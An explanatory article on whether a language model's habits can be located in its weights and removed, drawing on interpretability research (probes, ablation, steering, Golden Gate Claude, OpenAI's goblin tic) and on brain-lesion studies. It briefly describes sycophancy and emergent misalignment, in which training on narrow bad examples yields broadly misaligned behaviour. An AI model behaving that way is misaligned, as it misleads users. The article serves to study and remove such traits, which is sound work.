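# Can a behavioural disposition be located in a neural network's weights and removed?

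## What would it mean for a disposition to be located in a network?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds one token and repeats. A neural network computes these probabilities using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights define the network and are set by training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

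Training gives these models habits as well as knowledge. Some flatter their users, some open every answer with praise for the question, and at least one has kept bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. A developer might hope to remove such a habit by finding the part of the network responsible and deleting it. But the habit may be spread so widely that any cut either misses some of it or damages something else. Before asking which is true, it helps to know what a network's parts are and what researchers mean by "located", since they use the word for several different findings.

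### How a token passes through a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design as a stack of layers that all add to one running total, called the residual stream. The stream holds one vector per token, which starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers the network first turns it into. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding the result back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

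Layers come in two types, which alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's stream into another's. Some of its weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and consists of neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives its output as a sum over those neurons:

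y = σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the layer's input vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron has a key k, which is the pattern it detects, and a value v, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how well x matches k.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a model processes the token "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. An MLP combines the first and last names into one feature, then adds associated facts such as "plays basketball". An attention head carries the result to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it to predict the next word. Experiments on real models broadly fit this account. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews work that identifies middle-layer MLPs as the main store of such associations, with attention carrying the subject.

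### Why a habit is harder to place than a fact

Few prompts call up the fact about Jordan, and those that do nearly all mention him, so a researcher knows which token to examine. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many unrelated prompts. It gives the researcher no name or phrase to start from, and a single answer cannot show that it exists.

A fixation is a disposition to bring up one theme whether or not it is relevant. A tic is a recurring expression or pattern only weakly tied to what the text at hand needs, a definition that follows *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). To identify a tic, word counts must be compared with those in text written for a similar purpose, because technical terms often need repeating and reassurance can be an appropriate response to a personal disclosure. Flattery, which the research literature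 calls sycophancy, is a disposition that may or may not come with tics. Wu and colleagues point out that an assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence, and can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim.

A model's dispositions can vary with the setting. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 patterns of behaviour, such as financial risk-taking and obedience, using 3,200 scenarios that each offered a choice between two sensible ways of acting. There were four settings, in which the model decided for itself, gave everyday advice, recommended a strategy for a task or carried the task out. Within one setting, two halves of the scenarios gave nearly the same profile of a model, with a correlation of 0.933. Across settings, the average correlation fell to 0.76, and for some pairs of settings it was as low as 0.37. Models' questionnaire answers about themselves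 were a poor substitute for these tests, missing their actual behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average.

Dispositions can be measured, but the measurement is an average over prompts, and that average changes with the setting. Removing weights might end a habit in conversation but leave it in place when the same model writes code.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Researchers use it as a test case for removal because they can produce it on demand. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only to an increase in misaligned behaviour that appears outside the subject of the training examples and does not come from a loss of capability.

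### Why a direction is not a place

The simplest arrangement would give every feature of a text (that it is in French, say, or about basketball) its own neuron. This seems to be rare in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed one reason by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

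This packing of more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference. The arms of the pentagon are not at right angles, so when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. A space of many dimensions also has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. With superposition, one neuron takes part in several unrelated features, and deleting it affects all of them. The demonstration used toy networks, and the paper makes only cautious claims about how far it carries over to real ones.

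Researchers therefore look for directions as well as neurons. A trait direction, which some papers call a persona vector, is a direction in activation space along which a trait grows stronger or weaker. Researchers usually find one by taking the difference between the average activations on examples that show the trait and on examples that do not. Steering means adding that direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs, with the weights unchanged. To look for many directions at once, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations using a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set.

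A researcher can know exactly which direction in the residual stream represents flattery without knowing which weights put it there. The residual stream is a sum, so the amount of flattery in it at the last layer is also a sum, to which the embedding and every attention head and neuron may contribute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that activations represent information while weights read, transform and write it, and that identifying a feature does not directly reveal which weights create or use it.

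Searching the weights themselves is difficult in its own way, because a given computation may not belong to any single attention head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple subcomponents. In the attention layers, these typically spanned several heads. Cao and colleagues have since decomposed individual weight matrices in models of up to eight billion parameters.

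The size of a connection can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* analyses a one-layer transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. The connection is a by-product of the packing, and it makes predictions worse whenever it affects them.

### Four claims that share one word

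When researchers report that they have located a trait, they may mean any of these:

1. They can read the trait from the activations. Usually this means that a probe, a simple linear formula, predicts from the activations whether the trait will show.
2. They can induce the trait by acting on a part. That part is then sufficient for it.
3. The part is necessary, so that removing it stops the behaviour.
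4. They can remove the trait for good without other damage.

Ablation removes a component or a direction, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. To remove a direction v of length one, it replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v. Concept erasure goes further by transforming the activations so that a given concept can no longer be read from them. Both usually operate while the model runs. A weight edit permanently changes the weights of a trained model without retraining the whole model.

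In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such evidence by the claims it supports. Observing activations supports claims about correlation, while intervening on part of a network supports claims about the intervention's average effect on the prompts tested. An intervention does not show that the part is *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold on other prompts.

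A hypothetical model that often brings up lighthouses shows how much the claims can differ. Two entries in its residual stream, a and b, are normally 0. When a prompt leaves room for an aside, neuron A sets a to 1, and neuron B, a few layers later, sets b to 1. The last layer makes the model mention lighthouses whenever a + b is at least 1. Neuron B also fires on questions about safety at sea, and the model cannot answer those correctly without b.

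A researcher who looks at a finds that it predicts every out-of-place lighthouse, so the trait can be read from a. Setting a to 1 on a question about income tax puts a lighthouse into the answer, so a is also sufficient to produce the trait. The researcher then deletes neuron A, but the lighthouses stay, because b alone still brings the sum to 1. This is redundancy, where several parts can each do the same job, so losing one changes little. Nothing the researcher learned from a would have suggested looking at neuron B. Deleting neuron B as well ends the fixation, but the model now gives bad advice to sailors. A finer edit to neuron B might separate its two uses, if they depend on different patterns in its input.

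In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes to read quantities such as the depth of nested brackets from small networks, deleted the direction each probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. The models' dependence on the information became clear only when Jiang removed directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy. So a small effect from removing one direction is weak evidence that the model can do without the information.

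Some attention heads also have backups that take over when they are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model in which earlier work had documented eight backup heads for one task. The backups rank near the bottom in importance when heads are removed one at a time, but near the top once the three main heads are gone.

A probe can also read information easily from parts of a network that have little effect on its output, or read it poorly from parts that do affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the latents a truthfulness probe relied on with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing latents important to both the probe and the answers flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number important only to the probe flipped 6%.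 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse case as well, in an image model that counts objects. Parts in the middle layers influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them.

Sometimes one direction largely passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that can make a model's answers derail. Ablating it at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write it back, cut the derailed answers from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, and in a second run from 23 to 5. This is strong evidence that the direction helps cause the derailment, but it doesn't show which weights produce the direction or whether anyone could remove those weights without other damage.

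### What a matched random control is for

Any damage to a network changes something. A matched random control tests for the effects of such damage by applying the same intervention to a random part of equal size. In the derailing experiment, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers, but the derailing persisted. Without that comparison, general disturbance would have been a possible explanation for the drop to 9 in 50.

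Steering needs the same check. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing a model along a language direction turned its English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push of equal strength gave 2.7%. The gap was narrower in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), where a random direction shifted the behaviour under study by 6.58 percentage points, and by 7.81 at double the strength. The chosen direction still had a much larger effect, but a researcher who compared it only with an unsteered model would have misjudged that effect.

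Outperforming a random direction is a fairly low minimum standard. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and looked for a direction that carried the hint into their later explanations. In one model, the direction clearly outperformed a random one. But another direction, fitted by the same procedure with scrambled labels so that it could not represent the hint, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

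The equivalent control for a trait that comes from training is another training run. Domingues and colleagues pair twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with versions that have the same prompts but harmless answers. Models trained on the harmless versions show almost no emergent misalignment.

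## How does a fixation get into a model, and how far does it spread?

Two fixations are unusually well documented. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic made a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. From late 2025, OpenAI's models developed an unintended habit of mentioning goblins. Anthropic produced the bridge fixation by changing the model's activations while it ran. The goblin habit came from training, so the weights contained something a developer could try to remove.

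### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They worked on the residual stream halfway through the network. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, and it approximated each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is latent i's direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that latent is active. On a typical token, fewer than 300 of the fᵢ were above zero.

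Nearly all the passages that most strongly activated one of these latents referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text, and to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. To test how the latent affected the output, the researchers clamped it, holding its activation f at a fixed value c whatever the text. This adds (c − f)d to the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, c was ten times the latent's maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

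Anthropic then opened a version called *Golden Gate Claude* to the public for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not trained the model further or given it a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and the same weights without the clamp produced the ordinary Claude.

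The researchers clamped the latent at ten times the highest activation they had seen the model reach by itself. At lower strengths the latent was less specific, and it responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, points out that Anthropic's own scoring rated the median text where the latent was active as irrelevant to the bridge. That is a fair objection to the label, but the clamping still showed that pushing hard along one direction was sufficient to produce a fixation.

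Another direction had a somewhat similar effect. When the researchers clamped a latent for transport infrastructure, from a smaller autoencoder, to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

### The goblins

ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" first attracted attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

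With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the increase was larger, and OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rates per response therefore compare as follows:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

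The average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. But there were 39 times as many responses elsewhere, so they still contained a third of all the mentions.

The system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this. The rest seems to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

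That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI tracked the creature words during training both with and without the prompt. Their use grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As an example with invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.04%, which is still much rarer but also a fourfold increase.

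OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. It also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. Some of the playful answers that earn a reward contain goblins, so the model generates more goblins during training. Developers then reuse some of the generated answers for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. The next model is therefore more likely to use the word from the start. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. It is unclear how much of the growth came from the loop and how much came directly from the reward, since OpenAI reports no comparison run that lacked either.

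Figures from real use suggest that the spread was uneven. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports increases of 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality, and declines for Efficient and Professional. This is hard to reconcile with the near-equal growth during training. The training figures come from samples generated within a run, while the chart compares two released models whose users chose their own settings and topics, which may be enough to explain the difference. Outside Nerdy, the largest increases were in personalities that were also playful or had an attitude.

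OpenAI took four measures:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured goblins.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.
- It added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI needed the instruction because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt under which it was first rewarded. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted it the day before OpenAI published its account. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban.

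None of these measures changes the weights of a finished model. Retiring the personality and adding the instruction change the model's input, while the other two change how later models are trained. OpenAI reports no weight edit, perhaps because it judged one impossible or just more work than adding an instruction.

### How to count a tic

OpenAI's list of suspicious animals also included the frog, but most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate. A word count alone could not have settled that. Wu and colleagues propose two measures. Incidence is the share of responses that contain a pattern at all:

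I = (responses containing the pattern) / (all eligible responses)

Unwarranted incidence counts only the responses in which a reader judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate:

U = (responses containing an unwarranted occurrence) / (all eligible responses)

U would be much smaller than I for frogs, but close to I for goblins in answers about tax or software. Their review sorts tics into seven categories, each with a question that can't be answered by counting.

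| Category | What to look for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Frequent use of words such as "delve" | Is the word more common than in similar human writing, and does it make a needed distinction? |
| Stock framing | The same openings, summaries and offers to continue | Does the frame help the reader, or does it appear whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance | Does the structure advance the argument? |
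| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question or plan | Does the model assess the claim behind it? |
| Canned empathy | Generic reassurance for different disclosures | Does it address the particular case? |
| Local repetition | Repeated passages or explanations | Does the repetition teach or summarise anything? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, caveats, restatements | How much relevant information does the reader get for the effort? |

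The comparison text has to match in both purpose and register, and researchers also need to control for length, because a longer answer has more room for any pattern. They should test a list of suspect words on different samples from the ones they used to compile it.

The ratio of 78 to 1 is rough because it compares mentions per response, and people who choose a nerdy mentor may ask about fantasy games more often or get longer answers. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole ratio, but they could explain part of it. OpenAI's comparison of answers to the same task is stronger evidence about the reward because it avoids differences in what people ask.

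A small independent test shows how easily a measurement can miss a tic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written before OpenAI explained the cause, reports an hour of trying to elicit goblins with short single prompts. Asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 produced no goblins in ten attempts. A model that mentioned them in a fifth of such answers would still have about an 11% chance of producing none in ten. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", with no system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times in ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. In real use, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins most and GPT-5.2 least. The goblins usually appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for one. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats the results as evidence against a cause in training from feedback, but OpenAI's audit later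 pointed to a cause of that kind.

### Why a rewarded style leaves its setting

A model uses the same weights under every system prompt, so training that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can also make them more likely under others, though it doesn't always. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates when the effect spreads, using goblins as one of its test behaviours.

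Researchers fine-tuned small models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) on generated answers to ordinary user requests, all of which mentioned a goblin. They trained each copy under one of 15 system prompts. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the trained Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. For Llama, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. In a further experiment with three other training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt but only 0.4% under others.

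Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. The effects of training therefore spread widely if it changes this persona, but stay local if it takes place under a prompt far from the default. They measured this distance by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt before fine-tuning. Across four behaviours, greater distance went with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Penalising changes to the model's behaviour under the default prompt, a preventive method discussed in a later section, cut goblins under other prompts to about 4% to 6%.

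One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Models trained to mention goblins under it did so almost only under it, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the other prompts. Zhao and colleagues also found that training under one prompt spread the habit much further in models that already had it, so the first result may not count against OpenAI's account as much as it seems to. They trained models to mention goblins first with no system prompt and then under another prompt. The rate outside the second-stage prompt was 46.4% after the first stage and 68.0% after the second, whereas training under that prompt alone had left it at 0.4%.

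GPT-5.4's goblin habit may have spread in this way, since GPT-5.1 had a mild version of it months earlier. This is a conjecture, because these models are small and learned from examples, while OpenAI's learned from rewards during a far larger training programme.

To find where the difference shows up inside the network, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the trained model's activations at one layer with the untrained model's, at selected tokens. In models whose goblins stayed local, the habit depended mostly on activations at the system prompt's tokens. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, it depended on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. Middle layers mattered most. This narrows down where in the text and at what depth the habit has its effect, but it does not identify the weights responsible.

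### From one latent to a learned habit

GPT-5.5 may have had a goblin latent stuck at too high a value, much as Golden Gate Claude had a bridge latent clamped high. But the clamp held that latent high regardless of the text, so it doesn't explain how a model with a learned habit comes to bring the subject up at particular times. Something in that model's weights has to activate the idea of a goblin during a conversation about software, and that may involve many components even if they all act through one direction in the end.

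The goblin habit also extended to trolls, raccoons and pigeons. Removing a latent for goblins alone might leave the others in place, and would probably make the model worse at fairy tales. A broader latent for whimsical creatures, if one exists, could cover them all. To test this, a researcher would have to ablate that latent and check whether out-of-place mentions of creatures disappeared while appropriate mentions of frogs remained. OpenAI's account includes no such test.

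Learned fixations sometimes leave a simple trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including one with a fixation on cats. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For the cat model, the average difference decoded to words such as "cat" and "kitty". Adding more of this difference while the model ran steered a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist towards "cozy cat coffee".

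The trace seems to come largely from training on examples that all have something in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it, though sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The goblin fixation in OpenAI's models arose during long and varied training, so it may well have left a fainter trace than the cat fixation did. Finding the cat direction in a purpose-built model is therefore an easier test of a method than finding the goblin fixation would be.

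## What can damage to a part reveal about what the part did? The record of brain lesions

Neurologists have faced a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. They could not choose which part of a person's brain to remove, so they studied patients who had lost part of the brain through illness or injury.

Louis Victor Leborgne, a 30-year-old Frenchman, entered the Bicêtre hospital in 1839 after suddenly losing his speech. He stayed for 21 years, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* He could say only "tan", though he still understood other people. When he died in 1861, the surgeon Paul Broca examined his brain and found damage in the left frontal lobe. *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia* recounts that Broca then autopsied 12 patients and concluded that speech depends on the back of that lobe's lowest fold. Pierre Marie, Broca's former intern, later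 denied that this fold had any role in speech and attributed the loss of speech to damage in other regions.

Broca's method is lesion-deficit inference. A lesion is an area of damaged tissue, and the deficit is whatever the patient can no longer do. Like ablation in a neural network, it tests whether a part is necessary.

### What a dissociation is supposed to prove

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. This suggests that the two abilities are at least partly independent, but a simpler explanation is that both rely on the damaged part and the impaired ability demands more of it. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Similarly, if a developer cut a component from a language model and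 flattery fell while arithmetic survived, the developer might only have learned that flattery is more fragile than arithmetic.

In a double dissociation, one patient has damage to region *a* and loses ability A but keeps B, while another has damage to region *b* and loses B but keeps A. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, because if A were just the harder task, nobody would lose B and keep A. Researchers therefore long regarded double dissociations as the best behavioural evidence that the brain has separate modules for the two abilities. Few patients lose one ability completely and keep the other intact, so many researchers also accept cases where each patient is much worse at one task than at the other.

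### Lashley's search for the memory trace

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. He trained rats to run a maze, destroyed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested whether they still knew the way. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one experiment in which 19 rats had damage to between 14% and 50% of the cortex.

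If the maze habit were stored in one place, a lesion there should have abolished it, and an equally large lesion elsewhere should have left it intact. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that destroying any part of the cortex weakened the habit, and that the same amount of damage did the same harm wherever it was. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, recounts that Lashley had drawn two principles from such results in a 1929 book. Equipotentiality means that any intact part of the cortex can carry out the learning and remembering that a destroyed part did. Mass action means that performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue lost.

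Lashley used sight to test whether lesions disrupt a maze habit only by removing one of the many senses rats use in the maze. Blinding trained rats did not affect the habit, but destroying the visual cortex abolished it, even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze. The visual cortex must have contributed something other than vision.

His principles did not cover every habit. Rats that had learned to choose between compartments by brightness lost this habit only after damage to the visual cortex. The effect of a lesion's size also depended on how complex the habit was. Losing more than 15% of the cortex impaired a complex maze habit, while a simpler one remained after the loss of as much as 50%.

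Lashley saw two possible explanations for the maze results. The cells that hold the habit might be scattered evenly through the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. He favoured the second and called memory a property of the total mass of tissue. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he had concluded by 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

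Later researchers kept part of this view but largely dropped the claim that individual cells don't matter. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* credits his experiments with supporting the idea that memory depends on connected circuits and has no single location. *The Emergent Engram* describes work that identifies the particular cells active while an animal learns and treats them as the memory trace. This matters for removing a habit. If specialised cells hold the habit, a sufficiently fine tool could in principle pick them out, even if they are so widely scattered that a large cut in one place would only weaken it.

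### How arteries mislead

Most lesion studies of people use stroke patients. To combine many patients, researchers divide brain scans into small blocks called voxels. At each voxel, they compare patients with damage there to patients without it, and mark the voxel if the two groups' abilities differ significantly. This method treats every voxel as independent, but a blocked artery kills the tissue it supplies, so neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together.

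Lesion analysis can link an ability to the wrong region, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose speech depends on region A, and damage to either half of A prevents it. The artery that supplies A also supplies region B, which has nothing to do with speech. Of 100 patients, 20 have lost B and the front half of A, 20 have lost B and the back half of A, and 60 have damage elsewhere. The first 40 cannot speak, and the other 60 can. Damage to B predicts this perfectly, while damage to each half of A alone accounts for only 20 of the 40 cases. The analysis therefore links speech most strongly to B.

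Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this error using real scans from 581 stroke patients and simulated deficits. In each simulation they chose one voxel as the true site of an imaginary function, labelled every patient with damage there as impaired, and ran the standard analysis to see where it would place the function. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. On average, the centre of the area the analysis identified was 15.7 mm from the true voxel, which is enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the arteries, so a larger study of the same kind would produce the same errors with greater statistical confidence.

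The error was about as large, at 15.9 mm, when the imaginary functions depended on whole areas of cortex. Mah and colleagues also used a simulation to examine a dispute about spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. Some evidence pointed to two areas, one frontal and one parietal, while another lesion study pointed to a single area in the temporal lobe. In the simulation, damage to either the frontal or the parietal area usually caused the deficit, but the standard analysis placed the deficit in the temporal lobe. The temporal result could therefore have been an artefact, though the simulation doesn't settle where neglect comes from.

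They proposed multivariate analysis as a remedy, which uses the damage across the whole brain at once to predict the deficit. In the neglect simulation, it found both true areas. Karnath and Smith responded with a commentary. They and others had already proposed a multivariate method that used large predefined regions. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, objected that large regions would hide the error inside them. He also argued that adding lesion size to the standard analysis would make the error worse, because lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger than those beneath it.

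Later simulations support the diagnosis better than the remedy. Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, ran 384,780 analyses using lesions from 959 stroke patients. Each simulated function occupied a sphere about 2 cm across. Among the voxel-by-voxel analyses that found anything significant, a third missed the true region altogether, and on average 96.2% of the marked voxels lay outside it. The best combination of methods reduced this average only to 84.0%.

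Multivariate analyses had a slightly smaller share of wrong voxels than matched voxel-by-voxel analyses (93.6% against 98.5%), but they also recovered less of the true region (15% against 24%). Correcting for lesion size reduced the share of wrong voxels, contrary to what Nachev's argument would suggest. However, Nachev was concerned with displacement, while Moore and colleagues mainly measured overlap. They cite two earlier simulation studies in which multivariate results were displaced about as far as voxel-by-voxel results.

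Researchers can choose which parts of a neural network to ablate, unconstrained by the layout of arteries, so this particular bias need not arise there, but interactions between parts are harder to avoid.

### Damage at a distance

A lesion can stop a healthy region from working by cutting off signals it needs, which neurologists call diaschisis. The scan then shows damage in one place, while the patient's problem comes partly from another. A deficit can also result from a break in the fibres between two regions. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that patients may then have the same symptom even though their lesions do not overlap. Researchers try to allow for this with lesion network mapping, in which they look at what each lesion site normally connects to. They have also applied this method to personality change.

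Sometimes a second lesion undoes some or all of the effects of the first. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe one example, the Sprague effect, in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and further damage to the opposite superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, partly restores it. Since the second lesion cannot have replaced the missing cortex, some of the original loss must have come from how the surviving parts affected one another. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, cite a similar case in which a second lesion completely reversed spatial neglect.

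The brain also reorganises after an injury, so the result depends on when researchers test for it. Lashley cut one half of the spinal cord high in the neck and the other half lower down, which interrupted all the long fibres above the centres that control the limbs. Three months later the animals could walk with coordinated movements. Anyone who first examined them then might have concluded that the long fibres had no part in walking. A neural network cannot recover in this way while its weights stay fixed, but it may do so if it is trained further.

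### Double dissociations without modules

In the 1990s, researchers could check the logic of double dissociation with neural networks, because they could damage a network and know exactly what the damage was. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, did this with a network that mapped written words to their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and another refined the result. Damage to the first set mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, and damage to the second mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones.

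Random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit, even though the pattern looks like two modules. Two networks with damage to the same set could therefore show a double dissociation.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler design, with one layer of units for letters and another for meanings. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and treated the copies as 100 patients. Then they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Cuts among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. The networks had therefore developed some division of labour, but a double dissociation alone was not enough to locate it.

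These networks were usually worse at both kinds of word, but to different degrees. A pair of patients who each lost one ability entirely and kept the other would be harder to explain as random damage to one system. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater sensibly favours judging each case on its merits, alongside other evidence, instead of relying on double dissociation as a general principle. Researchers who study neural networks can also make many random cuts of the same size and report all the results, so that readers don't take two striking cases as representative.

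### When either of two parts is enough

Redundancy can cause a different error by making an important part look useless. In the earlier lighthouse example, neurons A and B could each produce the fixation alone. Measured by single lesions, each would therefore have a contribution of 0, even though removing both would end the fixation.

Game theory has a way of dividing the credit. The Shapley value, which Zavaglia and colleagues apply to stroke patients, averages the effect of removing a part over every order in which one could remove all the parts:

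φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over all n! orders of removal. S is the set of parts that remain just after part i is removed, and v(S) is how well the system performs with only those parts.

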